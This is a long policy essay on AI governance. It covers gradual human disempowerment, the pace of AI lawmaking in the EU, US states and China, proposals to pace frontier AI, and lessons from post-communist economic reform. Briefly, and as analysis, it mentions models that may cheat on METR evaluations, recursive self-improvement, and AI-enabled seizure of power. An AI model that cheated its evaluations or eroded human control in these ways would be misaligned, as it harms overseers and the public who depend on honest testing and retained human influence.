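Real steps are unlikely to be independent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that giving work and decisions to AI could slowly cost people their influence over society, even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system tried to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper gives more weight to a less obvious reason, that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of national income and consumers account for about 70 per cent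 of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and armies need soldiers. Even cruel regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

AI could remove that dependence. A state that raised its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that had replaced their workers would have more money to influence politicians and public opinion, and could use it to oppose laws protecting the remaining jobs. Meanwhile the economy might grow quickly, so the usual statistics would show nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for jobs that they think AI will soon do. That would make replacing workers with AI harder to reverse, since an office can go back to human staff only if there are trained people to hire.

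The chance of avoiding an irreversible step is much lower if each step makes the next one riskier. If the risk starts at 2 per cent and rises by half a percentage point with each step, the chance that all twenty stay reversible is about 24 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the risk stays at 2 per cent. Someone who judged each step separately might still approve every one.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that this picture leaves out how people react. The feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes matters worse, but he also expects resistance, such as that of the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and of today's unions bargaining over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also doubts the loss would be "global and permanent", because the European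 Union, China and the United States are introducing AI under very different rules. If public alarm stopped the process after ten steps, the chance that all of them were reversible would be 82 per cent.

But resistance has to succeed, and Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that strikes worked in the past because employers needed the strikers. This suggests that people can reverse the process only while their work is still valuable, and that period may end well before most of them feel any harm. Jedlička's alternative is not very comforting either, since he thinks resistance could lead to serious social conflict. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues can put a probability on their accounts, because no society has yet replaced most human work.

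A government can check how reversible its own steps are without settling this dispute. It could run a benefits office without its AI system for one week a year. If the staff could no longer do the work, the office would have lost the ability to go back, even if each change had seemed small.

### Decisions in quick succession

Small steps are also harder to learn from if they come too quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This would force societies to make "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession", on much the same matters that MacAskill's proposed convention would cover.

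MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, later wrote that a course chosen within twenty-four hours would have been "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that there would be no time for slow trial and error. If a new decision came up every three months and each took 18 months to evaluate, six experiments would be running at any time. Their effects would mix, so even governments that changed only one thing at a time would face the problem Popper saw in changing everything together.

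In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until superintelligent AI can advise on them. For example, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. But a group might use less advanced AI to seize a government before then, and superintelligence under that group's control would not help anyone remove it. Other opportunities close early because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the last major agreement on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

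Rivals who wait to learn which of them is ahead may lose the chance to make a deal. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. Both could then gain from a binding promise to share. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make that promise. An earlier promise would help only if the loser could enforce it or the winner chose to keep it, so negotiators would also need to agree on guarantees in advance. The dam survey carried no such risk because a single government was deciding what to do.

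## Whether lawmaking can keep pace with AI

If hard decisions about AI start to come up every few months, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the time it takes to make and amend a law will matter. Enough AI laws now exist to measure this. The European Union (EU) wrote one broad statute, while California, New York and China wrote narrower rules.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model, which can do thousands of different things, had no obvious place in this scheme.

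OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a week before the EU's member states agreed their joint position on the draft AI Act. They had already added a short passage on general-purpose AI, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for much more extensive requirements. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but the negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those who use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model must normally also test it for serious risks and report serious incidents.

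The negotiators could fill this gap within about a year because the law was still a draft. If the Act had passed in 2022, the Commission would have had to start again with a new proposal. Slow lawmaking leaves time to account for new developments, but the law protects no one until it takes effect.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

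The high-risk requirements should have followed in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to decide what a company must do to show this. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would move the deadline for most high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes the package as widely disputed and recently adopted. On the Commission's dates, more than six and a half years could pass between the first draft of the high-risk rules and the day companies had to obey them.

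Deckenbrunnen and colleagues doubt that the missing detail is entirely a fault. Abstract requirements can outlast a change in technology, and companies, auditors and regulators learn what the words should mean by arguing over real systems. The Act also obliges member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out a system under official supervision. On this view, fixing every detail early would cut this learning short. Officials could also correct many faults in the tests or standards without reopening the Act.

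This is a good reason to leave details out of a statute, but only if somebody is applying the law. Nobody has to meet most of the high-risk requirements yet, so regulators have had little to learn from. The sandboxes were supposed to reduce companies' uncertainty, but the Omnibus changed the sandbox rules too, which left companies unsure about the process.

### Smaller laws in California, New York and China

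California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, introduced SB 53 the following January, and the governor signed it nine months later. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and from 2027 a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether such definitions need updating.

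As introduced in March 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December only after legislators promised to amend it, and in early 2026 they replaced much of it with text modelled on California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

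China's internet regulator has issued a series of separate rules on AI. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. It lets users switch off personalised recommendations and requires companies with influence over public opinion to enter their algorithms in a state register. Rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. The later rules built on the first by reusing its register.

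China's generative AI rules show how quickly a regulator can draft and revise rules. The regulator published a draft in April 2023, after Chinese companies had begun to release rivals to ChatGPT. The draft made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version, published three months later, required only that developers take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted research that doesn't involve offering services to the public.

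| Rule | Proposal to final text | Proposal to taking effect | First revision or addition | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 38 months | 63 months, for enforcement against general-purpose models | About two years after entry into force | Missing standards and complaints about cost |
| California SB 53 | 9 months | 12 months | Yearly review of definitions from 2027 | The calendar |
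| New York RAISE Act | 9 months | 22 months | Before it took effect | A bargain with the governor |
| China, recommendation algorithms | 4 months | 6 months | Synthetic media rules, 9 months later | Deepfakes |
| China, synthetic media | 10 months | 12 months | Generative AI rules, 6 months later | ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals |
| China, generative AI | 3 months | 4 months | Labelling rules, 19 months later | Spread of unlabelled AI content |

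The comparison somewhat favors the narrower rules. Chinese officials do much of their bargaining before they publish a draft, and California's total would be 20 months if the count began with SB 1047. The American laws also restrict companies much less than the EU's does, and less demanding laws are quicker to agree on. Even so, these differences can't fully explain a gap between months and years.

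California passed SB 53 quickly, but the law was not sufficient. It had been in force for only about five months when Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in June 2026. The company's framework would keep California's requirements and add to them. SB 53 does not prevent these additions, which is the advantage of starting with a modest law.

The last column shows what prompted each revision, which matters more than the speed. A feedback cycle should begin when somebody notices that a rule works badly, but almost none of these revisions began that way. The EU and New York rewrote requirements that no company had yet had to follow. China mostly reacted to new products. Its labelling rules come closest to a feedback cycle, since its synthetic media rules already required labels and the regulator later specified how companies should attach them. Lawmakers are therefore learning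 more from events and lobbying than from the effects of their own laws.

### Five years in doublings

The time from the EU's proposal to its enforcement powers can be set against the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, this gives

63 ÷ 3.6 = 17.5 doublings, and 2^17.5 ≈ 185,000.

GPT-3, the leading public model when the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, had a time horizon of about nine seconds. Recent models manage about 40 hours, or a working week, which is 16,000 times as long. That is 14 doublings, or one every four and a half months. Applying the recent doubling time to the whole period from the proposal until the Commission gained its powers would give an increase of about 185,000 times. That figure is much too high because the doubling time used to be longer.

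The calculation is also very sensitive to its inputs. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, which would lower the multiple to about 55,000. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. That supports the trend, but over 63 months a 10 per cent error either way could put the multiple anywhere from about 60,000 to about 700,000. The horizons themselves are less certain, as a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

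A time horizon also measures something narrower than its name suggests. METR usually reports the task length at which a model is expected to fail half the time, and most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Task length is based on how long the work took people who, like a new employee or a freelancer, had no background on the task.

AI models seem to complete much shorter tasks in AI companies' own work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with the companies' own records. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models completed in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would be 18 months behind the benchmarks. Naam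 thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

The 185,000-fold multiple does not show that the AI Act was out of date, because laws age at different rates. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model that works for a week as for one that works for a minute, but a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations or a list of dangerous uses ages quickly. The stronger evidence that the Act fell behind is that its first draft did not provide for the kind of AI that now worries lawmakers most.

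Narrower laws take less time to pass, but they still don't keep pace with AI. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, California's nine months amount to 2.5 doublings, or a nearly sixfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete. The four months China took for its generative AI rules amount to slightly more than one doubling. For task length to double only once while California passed a bill, the doubling time would have to rise to nine months.

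### Slowing AI so that rules can follow

Many people in the industry now accept that AI development may have to slow down. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,386 signatures at last count. It asks the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories are not yet asking for a slowdown, but they want the option of one because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory adds that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that a badly designed one could make matters worse.

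In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a jurisdiction. They all worked on AI 2040, which begins with an international deal and slows AI by ten years, but in this paper they suggest that the United States might start with its own companies. Chinese developers learn from American models and might steal them, so slower American progress would also slow China's. They offered these ideas after less than a week's work and hoped to have a firmer proposal within a few months, which is roughly how piecemeal reformers would want them to proceed.

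Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. In September he turned from speeding up institutions to slowing down AI. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

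His November essay set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
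5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability before safety and security have improved enough.

The newest idea, the speed limit, would have a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own models. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the devices that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

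Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They find that a 60-day wait delays it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two sets of figures agree partly because they come from the same model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

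Judging by the laws above, a four-month delay would give China enough time to issue a set of interim rules, but California needed nine months for SB 53. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a company would have to hold back each new model for about 130 days to give a state like California time for one more bill. In practice the company would have to wait longer, because in Gould and Bostock's figures each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

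Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (the true figure may be slightly higher). The company put off one training run, from November to January, while its other research continued. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and Amodei can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its rivals but a small part of the time the world has to prepare. A commenter on the same page points out that Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work, which Lifland's estimate does not count.

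The waiting period may matter more for what regulators could do during it than for the delay itself. METR says an evaluation of a model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, so a 14-day wait leaves time for one set of tests and almost none to act on the results. In METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2, 47 days passed between observation and publication, which would fit within a 60-day wait. During the wait, the model would already exist and could be stolen, but the company could not yet have used it to build a better one.

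A speed limit also needs a definition of a "much more capable" model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and publishes the company's own figures, but finds drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without approaching the limit, just as developers can already get more out of a model than its training threshold suggests.

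### Who objects to slowing down

Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Amodei of using strict rules to lock in Anthropic's lead, and added that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause that month, days after filing confidentially to go public. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that the November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside the company. Doubts about Anthropic's motives do not show that the rules are bad, but they make the rules harder to pass, and the proposals have no effect on the feedback cycle if Congress ignores them.

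People who are more worried about AI than Amodei object that he asks for too little. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland still supports the first three principles and the waiting period, so the two sides could back the same bill while disagreeing about its purpose.

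Lawmakers also have to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let companies escape lawsuits by complying with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading by example encourages other companies to race as well. States can learn from their AI laws and revise them faster than the federal government can, so a federal law that overrode them would have to remain right for much longer.

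### Could AI speed up the lawmakers?

If AI can do a week of skilled work, governments might use it to shorten their own feedback cycles. The AI Act took 63 months, of which about 32 went to negotiation, nearly eight to legal checks, translation, votes and publication, and 24 to preparation by companies and regulators. If AI made the middle stage ten times as fast and halved the preparation time, the total would fall to about 44 months, which is still 12 doublings. Most of the remaining time would be negotiation, which took so long because governments disagreed about what they wanted.

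AI could help more with standards. Late standards caused much of the delay to the high-risk rules, and a good part of standards work is technical drafting and testing. But companies with competing interests write the standards together, and each would want time to check whether an AI-drafted clause favoured a rival.

METR's tests of AI models show how slow finding faults can be. METR runs a model about 1,000 times, which in theory takes a day. In practice the software breaks, some tasks need repairing, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated. Models also still lack the kind of judgement regulators need. According to Newsroom America, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. This weakness may not last, but for now AI speeds up testing more than it speeds up deciding what to test.

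Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* draws on research which found that public bodies benefit from installing AI tools only when they also change their routines, structure and culture. Xavier recommends reviewing rules every three or six months and writing triggers in advance, so that stricter controls apply automatically when a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. A three-month interval between reviews would be slightly shorter than AI's doubling time. Triggers would save the time needed to decide, provided that somebody can tell when a model has reached one, which Anthropic found difficult.

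Using existing powers saves more time than drafting laws faster. The Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations without a new Act, and in June 2026 the American government, without passing any law, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Companies would use the same tools to lobby, challenge rules in court and find ways round them, and they have the newest models first. Amodei's 60-day waiting period could reduce that advantage. It would stop a company from using a new model to improve later ones, but a regulator could still use the model to look for its faults. During that time, the government could get more use out of the model than the company could.

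Some of the delay in lawmaking is also useful. Using a model to write a draft in an hour does not shorten a six-week public comment period. A government could shorten the period, but comments from the people a rule will affect are among the easiest ways to find its faults before it does harm. China's regulator dropped its demand for accurate training data, which was impossible to meet, after a month of public comment.

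## Fast and gradual reform after communism

A government can consult at length while its old rules still work, but the countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had less time after 1989 because central planning was collapsing while they debated its replacement. Nearly thirty countries moved from a planned economy towards a market one, at very different speeds. No other episode offers so many cases of whole-system reform to compare, yet economists still disagree about the results.

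### What the reformers inherited

In a planned economy the state owned nearly everything, officials set prices, and the treasury covered factories' losses. *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* (Popov 2007) lists what this left behind: too much heavy industry and weapons production, too few services and small firms, and a pattern of trade between communist countries that made little sense at world prices. At the end of the 1990s, Russian electricity still cost about one US cent per kilowatt-hour, against ten cents in Western Europe. Russia used this cheap power to turn largely imported bauxite into aluminium, its third most important export. If the government had raised electricity prices to the world level overnight, the smelters would have closed. Popov doubts that the country could have paid for enough new jobs for workers at such energy-hungry plants.

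"Shock therapy" meant tackling all of this at once. Governments freed prices so that goods would return to the shops, and they cut subsidies and printed less money to keep those prices from rising out of control. They opened their borders to trade, which exposed state monopolies to foreign competition, and privatised state firms quickly so that somebody would have a reason to run each one well. Supporters wanted these measures together because each made up for a weakness in the others. Iwasaki and Suzuki (2014), in *Radicalism versus Gradualism*, trace the package to the "Washington Consensus", ten policies that officials and economists in Washington recommended to developing countries during the crises of the 1980s.

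Few countries carried out the whole package of reforms quickly. Poland freed most prices and opened its trade at the start of 1990 but took years to sell its large state firms. Russia privatised quickly, while many of its other reforms stalled. People who disagree about whether "shock therapy" worked are therefore often talking about different policies.

Economies shrank at first in almost every post-communist country. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, reports that output fell by an average of about 17 per cent in 1992 alone, or about 14 per cent excluding the countries at war.

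### The case for speed

David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs, American economists who advised the Polish government, argued for fast reform in 1990. According to Iwasaki and Suzuki, who surveyed 137 contributions to the debate, Lipton and Sachs considered speed the most important element of reform. Supporters of fast reform had largely political reasons. They feared that communists would return to power, and they wanted to create a middle class that would defend democracy and markets.

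Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister behind Poland's programme, wrote that the fall of an old regime is followed by a short period of "extraordinary politics", when people will accept hardship for the common good. He thought reformers should use this period before parties and interest groups return to their usual bargaining. Like the economists whom Roland criticised, he also wanted reform to be fast so that it would be irreversible, an understandable aim in a country that feared the return of dictatorship.

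Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made an economic argument in 1992 about an economy in which state factories must still buy at official prices while private firms may pay what they like. Suppose a state factory can turn a tonne of timber into railway sleepers worth 100, but may pay only 20 for the timber. A private workshop can turn the same tonne into garden chairs worth 50. The sawmill sells to the workshop for 30 and both gain, but the country ends up with chairs worth 50 instead of sleepers worth 100. The loss grows if trains then stop running for lack of sleepers.

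If the government freed all prices, the factory could outbid the workshop. If it enforced the old system, the sawmill would have to deliver to the factory. Output falls under partial reform, when some buyers are free to bid and the state is too weak to enforce its remaining orders. So the argument counts against partial reform by a weak state, and a strong state might avoid the problem, as China did.

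### The case for going slowly

Peter Murrell, an economist at the University of Maryland, argued in 1992 that drastic changes to state firms could hinder new private businesses. He thought the successful reforms in Central and Eastern Europe had come from many small institutional changes over time.

In 1999 Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, used this to criticize the Washington institutions. He argued that rapid reform had badly damaged Russian society and that countries needed working institutions, such as courts and regulators, before markets could do much good, though he accepted that governments had to bring inflation and deficits under control early on.

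Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer gave another explanation for the slump. A factory under central planning often depended on particular suppliers, and production stopped if one essential part failed to arrive. When the planners left, firms needed time to find new partners. Popov thinks such explanations account for only a small part of the slump. He blames it mainly on the sudden change in prices, which made whole industries unprofitable faster than the country could replace them.

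His model of this is simple. A fifth of the economy cannot survive at market prices. The country invests 10 per cent of its output each year, all of it in the healthy industries, and each unit invested adds a third of a unit to yearly output. If C is the output of the healthy industries and Y is total output, then

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ + Yₙ/30.

The government chooses how fast to let the doomed industries shrink. The model gives the following output for each year, as a percentage of what the country produced before the reform.

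| Shrinkage of the doomed industries | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 83 | 89 | 95 | 101 |
| 30 per cent a year | 97 | 97 | 100 | 105 |
| 10 per cent a year | 101 | 105 | 109 | 115 |

Popov assumes that old machines wear out at a rate of 10 per cent if nobody replaces them. If industries with no future shrink at that rate, output never falls. Shrinking them more slowly would mean spending money on new machines for them.

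The model assumes that a government can choose a speed of reform and keep to it for a decade. It leaves out the managers of factories due to close, who would have ten years to lobby for more subsidies, and the possibility that the government will abandon a gradual reform before finishing it.

### What the comparisons found

In an early comparison of 28 economies in the first half of the 1990s, Martha de Melo, Cevdet Denizer and Alan Gelb found, as Iwasaki and Suzuki report, that countries which freed their economies faster also grew faster. In a 1996 study summarised by Hellman, Anders Åslund, Peter Boone and Simon Johnson found that the link between the extent of reform and the fall in output disappeared once they allowed for a few other differences between countries. They still favoured rapid reform because they thought gradual reform gave the old communist elite time to enrich itself.

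Popov also used regressions to estimate the separate effects of different factors on output in 28 economies, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia. Three factors explained 83 per cent of the differences in output between 1989 and 1996: how distorted the economy was at the start, inflation, and the strength of the rule of law relative to the level of democracy. Adding a measure of how far each country had liberalised its economy made no significant difference.

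The third factor is the strength of a country's institutions. Popov argues that countries that introduced competitive elections before they had reliable courts and police lost the old means of keeping order without gaining new ones. He thinks strong institutions explain why China's gradual reform and Vietnam's rapid reform both succeeded. Vietnam freed most of its prices in 1989, before Poland did, and its output did not fall.

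Popov's results differ for the years after the slump, 1995 to 2005, when countries that kept liberalising grew faster and the distortions left by central planning no longer mattered. He therefore agrees with supporters of fast reform that markets were worth having, but disagrees about how fast to introduce them.

Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy judged rapid reform much more favourably in a 2016 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that supports free markets. They used scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which rates each country from 1 for rigid central planning to 4.3 for the standards of an industrialised market economy. They generally counted a country as a rapid reformer if its score rose by at least one point in the first three to four years.

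The rapid reformers did better on almost every measure, with shorter recessions, higher incomes and, after 25 years, better institutions. In the slower countries of the former Soviet Union, the share of people living on less than two dollars a day rose above 40 per cent before it fell again, while in Central Europe and the Baltic states it stayed very low. Havrylyshyn and colleagues also reply to Stiglitz that no post-communist country built good institutions first and freed its markets afterwards, though several leaders who delayed reform said they were doing so. This is a fair warning about promises to build institutions first, but it does not show how a country that kept such a promise would have fared.

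Havrylyshyn and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between reforms and results does not prove that one caused the other. They also report that their explanation does not fit Belarus, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan well, since these countries reformed least but did slightly better economically than the gradual reformers. Gas revenues helped Turkmenistan, and Russian subsidies worth 10 to 20 per cent of national income helped Belarus, but Havrylyshyn and colleagues still call the result a puzzle.

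Several reviews have since pooled the separate estimates. *Does Reform Work?* (Babetskii and Campos, 2007) collected 43 studies of how reform affected growth. About a third of the estimates were positive, a third were negative, and a third were inconclusive. The results depended mainly on how the researchers measured reform and whether they accounted for institutions and starting conditions. *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, a later review of 60 studies by Babecký and Havránek, found that a typical reform reduced growth in the short run and strongly increased it in the long run, with the best results from opening up to foreign trade and investment. Iwasaki and Kumo pooled 3,279 estimates from 123 studies and found that the benefits of reform policies were small but real, while inflation and regional conflict did great damage.

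Most of the evidence in these reviews suggests that freer markets eventually brought benefits, and that inflation and war were worse than either reform strategy. It remains unclear whether faster reform made the first few years better or worse.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that researchers put the same country in different groups. Havrylyshyn and colleagues count Hungary as a rapid reformer, but Hellman notes that its government rejected the radical approach and chose to go slowly. Hungary could do so because it had already made many changes under communism. Its high score measures how far its reforms had gone, not how fast it moved after 1989.

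Russia matters even more because its slump was so severe. Stiglitz treated it as a rapid reformer, mainly because of its privatisation. Havrylyshyn and colleagues call it an "aborted big-bang", since its score rose almost as quickly as Poland's between 1991 and 1994 but the government then reversed some of the reforms. Both descriptions are reasonable, but counting only countries that kept their reforms as rapid reformers excludes the worst failures of rapid reform and makes the strategy look safer than it was. A government choosing a strategy has to consider the risk that it will start reforming quickly and then reverse some of its reforms, as Russia did.

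The direction of cause is also uncertain. A government whose economy is recovering can keep reforming, while one facing a deep slump may lose office or give up. High reform scores would then be a result of good economic performance as well as a cause of it. A researcher can reduce this problem by looking only at what a government did in its first months, but even those decisions depended on how bad conditions already were.

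Starting conditions also varied widely. Output in the Baltic states fell by between 36 and 60 per cent in the early 1990s, although they liberalised more than any other former Soviet republics. In Uzbekistan, one of the slowest reformers, it fell by 18 per cent. These figures do not prove that gradual reform worked better, because the Baltic economies had been closely tied to a Soviet market that vanished, and their output might have fallen steeply at any speed of reform. War also reduced output in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Croatia, Georgia, Macedonia and Tajikistan. Hellman leaves these six countries out of his comparisons, and Popov adjusts for the fighting.

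Geography helped some of the rapid reformers. Countries near Western Europe could hope to join the European Union, which required competitive markets and the rule of law. In 1998, after the EU warned Slovakia that it might fall out of the first group of new members, voters replaced their prime minister with a reformer. Havrylyshyn and colleagues reply that the Baltic states began their reforms several years before the EU accepted them as candidates. This is good evidence that membership was not the only motive, but the hope of joining could still have motivated governments long before any formal process began.

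Even the size of the slump is uncertain. Soviet statistics exaggerated output, since planners rewarded factories for producing things nobody wanted, and later figures missed much of the unofficial economy. Both errors make the fall look larger than it was. If the errors were worse in the Soviet Union than in Poland, they account for part of the gap between the two groups.

Finally, there are too few countries to separate all of these causes. One of Popov's main equations uses six factors to explain 28 countries, or fewer than five countries per factor. Adding a seventh factor, or moving one country to another group, can change the answer. Popov declared the debate over in 2000, but Iwasaki and Suzuki's 2014 survey found no sign of agreement. It classed 95 of 137 studies as favouring gradual reform and 29 as favouring speed. But this is a count of opinions, and only about a third of the studies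 used numbers to support theirs.

### Did rapid privatisation cost lives?

The most serious charge against shock therapy is that it killed people. Death rates rose sharply in the former Soviet Union after 1990. In Russia, the annual premature death rate among men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*.

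Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed part of the rise in deaths on mass privatisation. They defined this as the transfer of at least a quarter of a country's large state firms to private owners within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to managers and workers. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in men's death rates, even after adjusting for price reform, trade reform and changes in income. Part of the effect probably came through unemployment. The effect was weaker where more people belonged to social organisations, and it was no longer significant where more than 45 per cent did.

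Two groups of economists reanalysed the data and rejected this conclusion. In a letter to The Lancet, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) corrected the coding of which countries had mass privatisation, allowed one or two years for the policy to affect health, and accounted for countries' different existing trends in death rates. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the link, and any two removed it. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, also found that the claim did not hold when they used the same data with more plausible assumptions about timing.

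In *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied by accusing the critics of "data torture" and noting that some had received money from organisations that supported privatisation. Their objection to the time lag has some merit, because a man who loses his job can drink himself to death within months. But allowing for different trends in each country is a standard precaution, and a result that disappears after two reasonable changes is weak evidence for how many deaths privatisation caused.

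*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compares 20 Russian towns, rather than countries, that each depended on one large employer. In ten of them the state had handed over at least 90 per cent of the employer's shares within two years, and in the other ten it had handed over less than half. The researchers paired towns that were similar in 1991 in population, health care, pollution, death rates and other respects. Interviewers visited nearly 14,000 households and asked people what had happened to their parents, siblings and partners.

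Among the men traced, 10.6 per cent of those in the fast-privatised towns died between 1992 and 1998, compared with 9.3 per cent in the slow ones. After adjustment for age, education, work, drinking and smoking, the risk of death was 13 per cent higher in the fast towns, with a plausible range of 1 to 26 per cent. Two checks support the result. The towns had similar death rates from 1985 to 1991, before any privatisation, and relatives who had lived elsewhere in the 1990s showed no such difference.

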